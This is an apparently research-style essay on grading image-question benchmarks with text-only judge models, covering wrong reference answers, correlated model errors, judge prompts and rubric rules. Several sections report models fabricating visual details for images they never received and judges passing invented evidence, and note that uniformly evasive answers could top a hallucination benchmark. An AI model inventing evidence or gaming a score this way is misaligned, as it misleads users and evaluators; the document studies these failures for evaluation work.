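This rule works because the writers left out anything that wasn't essential. If the wheelchair rubric also required the answer to mention that the step is concrete, many good answers would fail. Only 28.5% of the questions have more than one criterion. The rest have a single criterion stating what the answer must contain, and the supporting details in the reference only help the judge interpret that criterion.

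Criteria make grading more consistent. When Guo and colleagues had judges from three companies grade the same answers from five models, each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the criteria. But if a criterion is wrong, the judges can all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't replace checking the rubric against the image.

Most of the effort came from the three rounds of review. The first round cut the number of questions to 1,164, the second cut it to 559, and the third removed only a few more. The team wrote between six and seven questions for every one it kept. Reviewers could also send a question back for changes, and it then had to restart from the first round. A benchmark of ordinary visual questions would probably lose fewer, since it could keep those that test only perception.

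### What wrong references do to the scores

Reviewers miss some mistakes, and their effect on the scores is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $w$ of the references are wrong, and a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly. If the model's mistakes are independent of those in the references, and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong reference, the expected score is

$$\text{score}=a(1-w)$$

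If 5% of the references are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 85.5%. Chance matches between wrong answers and wrong references could add at most half a percentage point to the second score.

Errors of this kind lower every score but keep the models in the same order. They do more damage to the list of failures, which developers use to decide what to improve, because the benchmark's false rejections make up a growing share of that list as models get better. The model that is right 90% of the time is marked wrong on 14.5% of the questions, and nearly a third of these failures are false rejections. A model that is right 98% of the time is marked wrong on 6.9%, and about 71% of its failures are false rejections.

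The calculation also assumes that the judge follows the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this on text questions by replacing reference answers with incorrect ones. The judge model's scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The same might happen when a correct reference describes a clock with 13 hours, because the judge may have learned that clocks usually have 12. The writer could prevent this by adding that the clock really is unusual.

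### References written by a model

Using a model to write the references is cheap, but its mistakes will be correlated with those of the models under test. If GPT-4o had written the reference for the pocket watch it misread, the judge would have passed a model that made the same mistake and failed one that read the watch correctly.

The effect on the scores can be large. Here again 5% of the references are wrong:

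| Model | Questions it gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 95% |
| Its mistakes are unrelated to the reference writer's | 90% | 85.5% |
| It repeats half of the reference writer's mistakes and avoids the rest | 90% | 90% |
| It repeats all of the reference writer's mistakes | 90% | 95% |

A model that repeats all of the reference writer's mistakes gets the same score as a perfect model. It scores 9.5 points higher than an equally accurate model only because it is wrong about the same pictures as the writer.

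Models do share mistakes, although probably not to this extent. Guo and colleagues sorted failed answers into 11 causes, such as misjudging a size or missing a decisive clue. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same cause. The 80% figure overstates how often a wrong answer would match a wrong reference, because two models can misjudge the same distance and still give different answers.

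*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes, though in grading text rather than in reading images. On 92 health answers that one model had graded wrongly, three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

Human checks reduce the problem if they cover all the references. In *CaptionQA*, OpenAI models wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the questions independently. People reviewed a question only if either model disagreed with the original answer, which cut their work by more than 90%. On samples of 50 questions per type of image, the share of correct questions rose from 86–88% to 95–100%. But a mistake that GPT-5 and Gemini shared with the question writer would have stayed in the benchmark. GPT-5's score of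 nearly 98% when given the images is therefore partly a result of using GPT-5 to select the questions.

Bitton and colleagues had people check every reference that GPT-4 wrote, but they warn that models trained on GPT-4's output may still have an advantage when GPT-4 is also the judge.

### How many references are wrong

*CHIRP* (2025) found 9 wrong reference answers in a sample of 100 questions from GQA, an older visual benchmark with more than 22 million questions. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be from about 3 to 15%.

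Newer benchmarks also vary widely. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke, reports a check of 2,800 multiple-choice questions that found annotation errors in 12.9%. After these questions were corrected, the models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on them than on the full benchmark, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. The two sets of questions differ, so the corrections may not explain the whole increase.

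*TraceAV-Bench* (2026), which has 2,200 questions about long videos, reports faults in 13 of 330 questions, or 3.9%. Four of these faults were ambiguous wording rather than wrong answers. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with images and sound, about 2.2% of the reference answers were wrong. These errors were mostly in fine visual counts, illegible price tags and conflicts between sound and image. A developer with little time could therefore check counts and small text first.

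People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, so probably not many more than 7% of its reference answers are wrong, unless those people made the same mistakes as the reference writers.

Audits can also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one person checked image labels, including 30 that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. This person never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If a checker like this found errors in 5% of a benchmark's references, the true rate would be about 7% (5 divided by 0.71). The 29% comes from one person and only about 14 wrong labels, so another checker could be much better or worse. Developers could measure their own checkers' miss rate by mixing a few deliberately wrong references into an audit.

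A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate but finds the errors slowly. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long documents, looked at questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. Such a list contains many wrong references, for the same reason that a strong model's failures are often false rejections. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the reference, but the researchers couldn't prove the reference wrong, so they left it unchanged. This method misses wrong references that the system agrees with, because those answers get full marks. To find them, a person has to check some of the passed answers against the images.

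## Telling the judge to act as if it could see the image

Even with a good reference answer, a judge that can't see the image may refuse to grade an answer, or mark it down because it can't check the answer against the image. Telling the judge to act as if it could see the image may prevent this.

Developers have dealt with such refusals in related tasks. In *Thinking Before Looking* (2024), a language model that never receives the image writes reasoning steps for a vision-language model that does. The prompt describes the language model as "blind" and tells it to avoid phrases such as "I cannot answer".

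Telling the judge to act as if it could see the image may make it more willing to give a grade, but it adds no information about the image. The judge doesn't need to pretend if the reference is enough to grade the answer, and if it isn't, pretending can only replace a refusal or a failing grade with a guess.

Suppose ten answers each depend on a claim that the reference doesn't cover, and seven of these claims are true and three are false. A judge that fails every answer it can't verify wrongly rejects seven, while a judge that acts as if it could see the image and accepts all ten wrongly accepts three. The second judge makes fewer errors here only because most of the claims are true.

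### Where the wording appears

The prompts in *Instructify* (2025) and *Visual CoT* (2024) include the instruction "Answer all questions as you are seeing the image." Both prompts are for writing training conversations, not for grading: a language model writes the conversations about a picture from text that describes it. The instruction makes the conversations sound as if the model saw the picture. A vision-language model trained on answers that began with "according to the caption" might mention captions that its users never wrote. Judges don't write training conversations, so this reason for the instruction doesn't apply to them.

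Published judge prompts with this wording are hard to find. No published test seems to compare the same judge with and without it, so its effect on grades is unknown. The Vibe-Eval prompt only mentions that the exchange is about an image a user shared.

*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) includes the warning "Do NOT assume seeing the image yourself" in a judge prompt. The judge compares two answers that a model gave to the same question, one with the image and one without. It must decide whether the image influenced the answer, using only the question and the differences between the texts. The judge still has to look for details that "plausibly come from visual evidence", so it could mistake a plausible invention for something the model saw.

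### Admitting the limit and vouching for the text

In their prompt for VisIT-Bench, Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, GPT-4, is "just a language model", but tell it that the description of the image will be detailed enough for accurate judgments. The prompt also includes a ready-made reply in which the judge agrees to the task, which may make a refusal less likely.

In one example, the question is whether a skier's trousers are the same color as the shoes. One candidate answer is "no", and the other adds that the trousers are burgundy and the shoes white. The judge lists both colors, attributes them to the description, and chooses the fuller answer, so anyone with the description can check its reasoning.

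The assurance holds only if the description covers what the candidates claim. Crowdworkers blamed the description for a wrong GPT-4 answer in 3.6% of the single-image cases and 6% of the cases with several images, and the researchers discarded those cases. But this check covered only GPT-4's answers, and other candidates could make claims that the description neither confirms nor contradicts.

Another of their examples contains such a claim. It describes a badly charred pizza with mostly unrecognizable toppings and asks what someone means by calling its maker very talented. The reference answer is that the person is being sarcastic. One candidate answer misses the sarcasm completely, while the other comes closer but also lists pepperoni, onion and mushrooms as toppings. The judge reasonably prefers the second answer, but its explanation never mentions the toppings. A judge told that the text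 is sufficient may be less likely to point out a gap in it.

Although the prompt told GPT-4 to act as if it could see the image and asked it to choose an answer, it called a tie in 10–15% of cases. When a reply was unclear, the researchers had ChatGPT extract a choice from it, and they recorded a tie if there was none. In the one refusal they print, the judge declined to choose because both answers were wrong, not because it couldn't see the image. The description was of a map with New Hampshire highlighted, and the candidates had answered Virginia and the Massachusetts Bay Colony.

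*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) also tells its grader that the ground truth contains what it needs to decide "easily". But in the same prompt, the paper tells the grader to use its best judgment if the ground truth is ambiguous, which for a text-only judge could mean guessing what the image shows.

A prompt can also tell the judge that the reference has gaps. *OViP* (2025) tells its judge that it has no access to the image and that the reference "may be incomplete". It instructs the judge not to rate a response much more detailed than the reference as very good. *SciEducator* (2025), which concerns scientific videos, has the opposite rule: an answer with more detail than the reference should count as correct. The rule in *OViP* penalizes true details that the reference leaves out, while the one in *SciEducator* accepts invented details.

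### Deferring to the reference

The prompt in Guo and colleagues' *Humanity's Sixth Sense* lists what the judge receives and describes the reference answer as "authoritative and correct", but it doesn't mention whether the judge can see the image or video. *Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning* (2024) has the judge decide only whether a generated sentence means the same as a reference sentence. The judge must answer "true" if they mean exactly the same thing and "false" if they are completely different, which leaves no suitable verdict for a partial match.

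The labradoodle answer from earlier shows how the three approaches differ. If the reference is "four", a judge told to act as if it could see the puppies might accept or reject the breed on a guess. So might a judge told that the text is enough to judge accurately. A judge that grades only the criterion "says there are four puppies" can pass the answer without assessing the breed. Deferring to the reference is therefore the safest approach when the criteria cover everything that matters. Its main drawback is that it gives the judge no reason to report a suspicious reference.

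Guo and colleagues give their judge six rules. The earlier example of the café entrance photo can illustrate how the rules treat false details. The reference answer is "No. There is a step up to the door and no ramp." The criteria are "Answers no" and "Mentions the step". A candidate answer reads, "No. There is a step at the door, the ramp beside it is too steep, and a sign says the café is closed." The photo shows neither a ramp nor a sign.

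| Rule, in short | Effect on this answer |
|---|---|
| 1. The answer must actually assert what a criterion requires. Near misses and hedges earn nothing. | It asserts both required points, so it meets both criteria. |
| 2. Meaning matters, not wording. | "A step at the door" matches "a step up to the door". |
| 3. An answer fails a criterion if it also states a contradicting alternative. | Neither false detail contradicts "no" or the step. Adding "but a wheelchair user could get in alone" would contradict the first criterion. |
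| 4. Extra correct detail has no effect. Extra incorrect detail matters only if it contradicts a criterion. | The judge disregards the ramp and the sign. |
| 5. The reference is right if the candidate disagrees with it. | The judge must treat the ramp as false, but under rule 4 this doesn't affect the grade. |
| 6. The judge may not invent criteria. | It can't fail the answer for making things up. |

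The answer passes with two invented details. The judge could have caught the ramp, because the reference rules it out, but it had no way to check the sign. A developer who wants to penalize the ramp could add the criterion "Does not claim that there is a ramp", or change rule 4 so that any contradiction of the reference counts against the answer. The broader rule would catch more errors but also fail good answers whenever the reference was wrong about a minor detail. Neither change would catch the sign unless the reference or a criterion covered it.

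The rules also leave some room for interpretation. In the researchers' comparison of three judges, GPT-5.6 Terra was on average 2.4 percentage points stricter than the main judge, Claude Opus 5.

### Models that describe images they never received

A judge that acts as if it could see the image may also write explanations that claim to have seen details in it. The closest evidence comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which studied how vision-language models answer questions about missing images.

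They wrote 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and handwriting. They sent these to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Every model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

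Many of these responses were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas license plate "BYR 3342" on a nonexistent car and counted exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Models produced more mirages when the prompt implied there was an image. Most did so 90–100% of the time when instructed to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". The rate also rose sharply when the prompt gave the number of attachments as one. Telling a judge to act as if it could see the image would plausibly have a similar effect.

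Another of their experiments could seem to support telling the judge to act as if it could see the image. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers removed the images without telling them. When the researchers told one of the models, GPT-5.1, that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell further on all three benchmarks in this comparison. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

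But the warning also told the model to guess, so it isn't clear whether the admission or the request to guess lowered the accuracy. The researchers suspect that a model that behaves as if it had the image relies more on hidden patterns in the benchmark. Such patterns can help a model guess an answer, but a judge already has the reference answer and only needs to compare the given answer with it.

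The same paper gives a reason not to trust explanations that sound visual. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations or those of models that could read images.

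Asadi and colleagues tested models that were answering questions, so applying their results to judges is an inference. A judge has a reference, so it probably has less to invent. The danger is greatest for claims the reference doesn't cover. If a judge accepted the labradoodles because "the puppies have curly coats", a reader without the photo couldn't tell that the judge had made up the coats. Invented details would also weaken Padlewski and colleagues' check for Vibe-Eval, in which they read the judge's explanations to find unsuitable questions.

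Newer models still sometimes invent visual evidence, even when told to be honest. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra questions without the images or videos and told it to admit when it lacked information. When asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, it replied that the director was too far away. The reference answer was also no, so the judge passed the response. A truthful prompt removes one reason for a model to invent details, but a developer still has to check whether the model invents them.

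### A prompt that allows an undecided verdict

The following draft states what the judge has, lets it leave a criterion undecided, and requires evidence from the reference:

> You are grading an answer to a question about an image you cannot see. You have the question, a reference answer written by someone who saw the image, a list of criteria and the candidate answer. Treat the reference as correct. Do not answer the question yourself or guess what else the image shows, but you may use general knowledge to understand the reference. Mark each criterion "met" if the candidate states what it requires and the reference supports it, "not met" if the candidate omits or contradicts what it requires, or "cannot be determined from the reference" if the candidate makes a claim that could meet it but the reference neither supports nor contradicts that claim. After each verdict, quote the words in the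 reference that support it, or name the missing information if the verdict cannot be determined. If the candidate says that the image does not settle the question, compare that answer with the reference like any other. Finally, list any other claims about the image that the reference contradicts or does not cover. They do not change the verdicts.

The earlier café answer blames a narrow door. If the criterion is "Gives a correct reason", the judge should return the undecided verdict and give the door's width as the missing information. If the criterion were "Mentions the step", the answer would fail.

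**Stating that there is no image** gives the judge no reason to describe one. The prompt in VIALS also includes this statement, and its judge almost always agreed with experts, so the statement is at least compatible with accurate matching. It might still make some judges overcautious, so the next instruction in the draft is to treat the reference as correct. The draft doesn't say that the reference is sufficient, because that would conflict with the undecided verdict. A developer whose questions have all passed the sorting test could say that it is sufficient and remove the undecided verdict.

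**The undecided verdict** separates wrong answers from gaps in the reference. Other prompts already include similar options. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a judge reads written descriptions of an image and a conflicting caption, then decides which one an answer mainly draws on, or chooses "neither". *CapRL* (2025) lets a model that answers questions from a caption reply "Can not answer based on the caption".

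In the earlier example of 100 answers, a judge that left the ten uncertain ones undecided would avoid the false rejections and the false acceptances. A person with the image could then grade those ten. Until then, if 70 of the other 90 answers passed, the developer would know that the score was between 70% and 80%. Several undecided verdicts on the same question would also suggest that its reference needs more detail.

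However, a judge may return the undecided verdict too often. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found a similar problem when they trained ten vision-language models to decline questions whose image was blank or wrong. The models produced mirages on 45–88% of such inputs before training and 3–18% afterward. But across four training runs, one of the models also declined 3.5–25% of questions that came with the right image. These models were answering questions and had been specially trained, so the rates may not carry over to a judge following a prompt. A developer should still check a sample of undecided verdicts to see whether the reference contained enough information to decide.

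Undecided verdicts also cause a problem in training, where every answer needs a reward. Counting them as zero would punish true claims that the reference omits, while counting them as one would reward invented claims. Leaving those answers out avoids both problems but discards some of the data.

The judge must also keep its verdict separate from an answer that says the image doesn't settle the question. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that this "cannot be determined". GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake caused it. The judge can confidently mark that wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, even though the cause can't be determined from the image. This is why the draft has a sentence about candidates that decline to answer.

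Letting the judge use general knowledge prevents some needless undecided verdicts. In an example from *CapRL*, the caption mentions a British flag, the question asks for the flag's color, and the correct option is that the caption doesn't specify it. A judge that strict couldn't match "a red, white and blue flag" to the reference "a British flag". But a judge that uses general knowledge might also make unsupported assumptions. It might accept "a yellow school bus" because school buses are often yellow, even if the one in the photo is white. The developer could include in the prompt one example of a valid inference and one of an unsupported assumption.

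Having the judge quote the reference makes its grades easier to audit. A simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the reference, and a person can then check whether they support the verdict. Guo and colleagues have their judge cite the candidate answer instead, which shows what the candidate claimed but not why the claim is right. Quotations make grading slower and more expensive, and a judge could decide first and look for a suitable quotation afterward. *OViP* and *SciEducator* have the judge give only a score, which is cheaper but leaves little to check.

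**The list of other claims** would record the invented ramp and the closed sign from the café example without changing the grade. It lets a developer count contradictions separately but makes the reply longer. A claim that the reference doesn't cover may well be true, so the developer shouldn't count it as an error.

A developer can test the effect of the pretense by running the same judge on the same answers with this prompt and with a version that tells it to act as if it could see the image. People who have the images should grade the answers too. The developer can compare the two versions on refusals, false acceptances, false rejections, and visual details in the explanations that appear in neither the reference nor the candidate answer. The sample should include many answers with claims that the reference doesn't cover, since the wording is most likely to matter for those.

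## Errors that come from grading without the image

Some of a text-only judge's errors have nothing to do with the missing image. In *Frame of Reference* (2026), a paper on dialogues about scenes, a judge's verdicts matched people's on 36 of 40 answers. The judge was sometimes too lenient about details. If the reference was "blue bottle", it might accept "red bottle" because both answers name a bottle. The text alone shows that this is wrong, so a better judge or a stricter prompt could fix it. Neither would help when the judge needs the image, such as when deciding whether the four puppies are labradoodles.

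The sorting test can also show what caused a wrong grade. If a person who has only the text grades the answer correctly, the judge or its prompt needs to be improved. If not, the developer has to change the question, the reference or what the judge receives.

### True details marked as invented

The best-documented cases of this error come from MMHal-Bench, a benchmark for hallucinations, which are statements that the image doesn't support. Sun, Shen and colleagues wrote its 96 questions for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), using photographs from the public OpenImages collection and choosing questions that made LLaVA hallucinate. The judge, GPT-4, received the question, a human-written answer, the candidate answer and a list of the kinds of things in the photograph, such as "Dog" and "Umbrella".

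GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 6. An answer with a hallucination could get at most 2, and an answer without one got at least 3. Within each range, more informative answers scored higher.

One question is about how many people are in the image, and the reference answer states only that there are four. A candidate answered that there were four people: a man, a woman and two children. GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination and gave it a 1, although *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that the answer was right. The list of the image's contents included "Girl" and "Person" but did not identify the four people. An equally informative answer not marked as a hallucination would have received a 4, so the extra detail lowered the score by three points. Prabhu and colleagues show another MMHal-Bench grading in which GPT-4 penalized a correct answer for details missing from the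 reference.

The MMHal-Bench prompt gives the judge mixed guidance on such details. It includes a warning that the human answer may not cover every object and a request to be "a bit more cautious". But one of its five graded examples marks a candidate's description of a dog near the water on a beach as false, on the grounds that there is no water in the image. Neither the human answer nor the list of contents mentions water. Whoever wrote the example may have checked the photograph, but a judge that sees only the text could learn from it that anything the reference omits is absent from the image.

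Estimates of how often this judge was wrong vary. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether two models' answers contained hallucinations. Most of the answers contained them, so a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed with people roughly two thirds to four fifths of the time. In a comparison of two models in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, the researchers disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases. Their count is broader because it includes both hallucinations that GPT-4 missed and ratings that undervalued helpful answers.

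This error gives longer answers lower scores, and the judge explains them with phrases such as "not mentioned in the reference". A developer can test for it by removing the extra details from some failed answers and grading them again. If "There are four people" passes and the longer version fails, the details caused the failure, and someone who can see the image can check whether they were true.

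Counting only contradictions as errors would prevent these rejections but also let invented details pass. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* instead gave GPT-4o the image along with the same text and prompt, which changed at least one conclusion. One of the paper's fine-tuned models scored below its starting model on the original benchmark (2.83 versus 3.06) but above it when the judge had the image (3.10 versus 2.71). The judge model also changed, so the image may not explain the whole difference.

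The original method is still in use. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade MMHal-Bench from the object annotations, even though it gives GPT-4o the image for another benchmark. Withholding the image presumably keeps the procedure close to the original, but it is no longer necessary, since GPT-4o can read images.

### A second correct answer

When a reference gives only one of several correct answers, the judge can wrongly reject the others. *RAcQUEt* (2024) studies questions that could refer to more than one thing in a picture, such as "What color is the t-shirt?" when several people are wearing one. In one example, GPT-4o describes the clothes of the person on the far right. In another, it asks which of four people the question refers to. If the reference described the person on the left, a text-only judge would probably reject both replies,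 and it couldn't detect that the question was ambiguous.

The way annotators categorize objects can cause the same problem. The study that reexamined MMHal-Bench also covered answers marked wrong on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. The reference was wrong or disputable in about 20% of the cases checked. For one picture, the reference answer was that there was no car, because the annotators had classed the vehicle as a truck. The distinction between cars and trucks varies between countries.

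If several strong models give the same answer and the judge marks it wrong, the question may have a second correct answer, or the models may all have made the same mistake. Someone has to look at the image to find out which.

A developer can reword the question so that only one answer fits, or list all the acceptable answers. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), the text-only judge receives such a list and passes a candidate that matches any entry. Each entry should be a complete answer. If the list is just "purple" and "white", a candidate that says the person on the left is wearing the purple t-shirt could pass, even though the person on the right is wearing it. Listing "The person on the right, purple" prevents this.

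### Two descriptions of the same person

Suppose the question is who is leading a meeting. The reference answer is "the man in the white shirt", and the candidate answer is "the bald man with glasses". Only the image shows that they are the same man. The descriptions have almost nothing in common, so a text-only judge is likely to mark the candidate wrong. The judge can also pass a wrong answer if two men are wearing white shirts, because a candidate that picks the wrong man can use the same words as the reference.

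These false rejections are hard to find because they look like ordinary mistakes by the model. Of the failures that Guo and colleagues sorted by cause, 20% came from misidentifying an object, person or role, and the share was 40% on questions about social roles and norms. If the judge failed some correct answers because they described the right person differently, those answers could be in this category.

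The human results suggest that this didn't happen often. The judge failed 10.9% of people's answers to questions about social understanding and 3.0% of their answers about time and causes. Even if all the failed social answers were false rejections, the judge would have wrongly rejected only about one in nine social answers. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, failed 53.9% of the social questions. Mismatched descriptions therefore probably explain only a small part of its failures, unless models describe people in less recognizable ways than humans do.

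The reference should identify the person by several details. It can also describe the other people to rule them out, for example "the bald man with glasses and a white shirt, standing by the whiteboard; the other man has a beard and a blue sweater".

Another solution is to label the objects. In *RAWDet-7* (2026), every marked object in an image has a number, and the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, compares two descriptions attached to the same number, so it never has to work out whether they refer to the same object. Its scores correlated strongly with people's in a study of 391 pairs of descriptions. A benchmark could number the people in a picture and ask for a number as the answer, which a simple program could grade. But the numbers would also show the model being tested where to look, and they would give the answer away if only the right person had one.

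### Correct answers with invented evidence

The café answer passed even though its ramp and sign were invented. A similar error occurred on an MMHal-Bench question that asks for a comparison of two views of a backpack. According to the reference, the left side of the image shows the inside of the bag, with a camera and two lenses, and the right side shows the outside, with a logo. The candidate described a top view and a side view. The image contains no side view, but GPT-4 found no hallucination and gave the answer 4 out of 6. The mistake is understandable for a judge that has only the text, since a "side view" could easily mean the outside of the bag.

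A model can also reach the right conclusion when it has misread the evidence. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is where a photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". A version of LLaVA that they had trained answered that it was the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston, and that a large sign gave the airport's name and location. The slogan names the city but not the airport, and Houston has more than one. The model seems to have misread the sign or made up part of its text. The answer would still pass if the only criterion were "says that it is an airport in Houston".

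This error is most likely when a question has few possible answers. A model that misreads the picture may still answer a yes-or-no question correctly about half the time. Guo and colleagues found that correct guesses made without the image also came with invented details.

The problem is hard to see in the grades because these answers pass. One way to detect it is to ask for the evidence in a separate question. If a model correctly answers where the photograph was taken but fails when asked what is written on the sign, it probably didn't get the location by reading the sign.

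When the evidence matters, it should be a separate criterion, such as "reports that the sign welcomes people to Houston". *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) scores hallucination separately from accuracy. A correct answer with no explanation gets a hallucination score of zero, but one followed by fabricated reasoning can get a higher score. The evaluator also doesn't penalize short answers for leaving things out. But a text-only judge would probably still miss the backpack's side view.

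### Vague answers

A vague answer rarely contradicts the reference, so a judge that looks only for contradictions tends to accept it. The MMHal-Bench prompt encourages this in another of its graded examples, which uses the Houston question. The candidate answers that the photograph shows an airport terminal entrance but that the specific location "cannot be determined from the image". The example labels this answer free of hallucination on the grounds that expressing uncertainty is fine. But saying that the location can't be determined is a claim about the image, and the slogan quoted in the reference shows that it is false.

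The rating scale can also reward uninformative answers. An uninformative answer without a hallucination gets 3, while the best model in the original results averaged 2.53. A model that replied "I can't tell" to every question could therefore have come first. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend also using a benchmark that measures helpfulness.

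A developer who sees hallucination scores improve should check whether the answers have also become shorter or less specific. To address this, the grading criteria should state how precise an answer must be. Under the prompt in *VISTAQA*, the judge must reject answers that are incomplete or "overly vague", but two judges could disagree about which answers those are. A criterion such as "names the city" is clearer. If declining to answer is acceptable, the developer can count it separately from right and wrong answers.

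### Generous ratings on hard questions

A judge grading on a scale with several steps can give an answer too much credit without marking it correct. Padlewski and colleagues found that Reka Core rated answers more generously than people did, especially on hard questions. Its scores for strong and weak models were also close together. With only 100 hard questions, this made Vibe-Eval poorly suited to measuring small differences between models.

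One hard question asks whether a graph has an Euler path, a route that uses every edge exactly once. A connected graph has one if zero or two of its points have an odd number of edges. The candidate stated this condition correctly but misread the graph, counted three such points and concluded there was no path. The reference answer gives a path. The judge noted that the conclusion was wrong but still scored the answer 3 out of 5.

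The judge could have spotted the misreading without the picture. The candidate's edge counts for the five points were 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 11. The total must be even, because each edge is counted twice, once at each end. The judge's explanation doesn't mention this inconsistency.

Partial credit probably accounts for some of the judge's generosity. The reference answers include reasoning steps where possible, and hard questions have more steps, so a wrong answer has more chances to earn points. The missing image may also contribute, but Padlewski and colleagues did not separate the causes. Human experts had trouble with partial credit too. They rated so harshly that most models' results looked almost random, and only GPT-4V and Gemini Pro 1.5 clearly stood out.

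Generous ratings distort scores more than rankings, and Vibe-Eval's ranking roughly matched the one from human raters. To measure this distortion, a developer can compare the judge's average rating with the human average on the same answers, separately for easy and hard questions. If the gap is large, a rule such as "a wrong final answer gets at most 2" would limit it.

### Stricter and more lenient rules

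*HallusionBench* (2023) tells its text-only judge to mark an answer correct if it doesn't conflict with the reference. Because the reference is always yes or no, this lenient rule does little harm there. *OPERA* (2023) tests long descriptions and has GPT-4 check each sentence against written descriptions of the objects in the image. GPT-4 marks a sentence as hallucinated if it differs from them in quantity, color, location, activity or direction, a standard the paper calls "quite strict".

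Suppose a developer moves from one kind of rule to the other when grading 100 answers that all contain the required fact. Sixty add nothing else, 30 add only true details that the reference omits, and 10 add a false detail. The benchmark is supposed to fail answers with false details, so 90 should pass.

| Rule for unlisted details | Answers passed | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
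| Accept all of them | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject those that seem unlikely | 90 | 6 | 6 |
| Reject all of them | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Accept all, with a fuller reference | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Reject all, with a fuller reference | 75 | 15 | 0 |

A judge's overall score can be correct even when many of its grades are wrong. If the judge that rejects unlikely details catches four of the 10 false answers and fails six of the 30 true ones, its score of 90 is exactly right, but 12 of its verdicts are wrong, two more than if it had accepted every answer.

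Assuming the fuller reference lets the judge check the extra details in half of the answers, it halves the errors under both the strictest and the most lenient grading rules.

A strict rule also affects models unequally. Another model might give the bare fact in 90 answers and add a false detail in 10. It would be just as truthful as the first, but it would score 90 instead of 60 under the strictest rule with the original reference.

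### Answers about the image itself

Sometimes the right response is that the picture doesn't fit the question. A model given a photograph of fruit and a question about a bus should say that there is no bus. Ahmed and colleagues had to grade many such responses when they trained models to decline. They showed each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image from a different field.

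One judge was GPT-4o-mini with a prompt from the *Mirage* study by Asadi and colleagues. It received only the response, without the question, a reference or a caption. If the response expressed no uncertainty about a missing or invalid image, the judge counted it as a mirage. The prompt was designed for tests with no image at all, so the judge looked for statements such as "I can't see an image". It often gave no credit to a model that had seen an image and correctly said the image was unrelated.

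The table covers responses from models before the training that did acknowledge the problem, according to the researchers' other judge.

| Image shown | Responses that acknowledged the problem | Counted as mirages anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 136 | 33 (24%) |
| Wrong, from the same field | 190 | 134 (71%) |
| Wrong, from a different field | 257 | 171 (67%) |

For their main results, the researchers replaced this judge with GPT-5.5 and gave it the question, the response and a caption of every image the model had actually received. They call the new judge "image-aware", although it read captions rather than the images. Each caption had at most 12 words and named the type of image and its main subject. If an image was blank, they told the judge so.

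This judge answered four questions about each response:

1. Does it give a substantive answer?
2. Does it state that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that it can't answer from this image?
3. If the image is unrelated, is the response about what the image really shows?
4. Does it describe the subject of the question as if it were present?

A fixed rule turned the answers into a verdict. With a blank or wrong image, a "yes" to question 4 always meant a mirage. Otherwise, a "yes" to question 2 or 3 cleared the response. For the question about the bus and a photograph of fruit, the rule would work like this:

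| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus is red." | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mirage |
| "This is fruit, so I can't answer." | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not a mirage |
| "The image shows apples and pears." | No | No | Yes | No | Not a mirage |
| "The photo looks unrelated, but the bus is red." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mirage |

In the example of the apples and pears, a judge without the caption couldn't tell whether the model had described the image or made up what was in it.

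Short captions were nearly as good as the images for grading. GPT-5.5 reached the same verdict with the images as with the captions for 97.9% of 12,000 responses. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, for wrong images from the same field, where two pictures can have almost the same caption.

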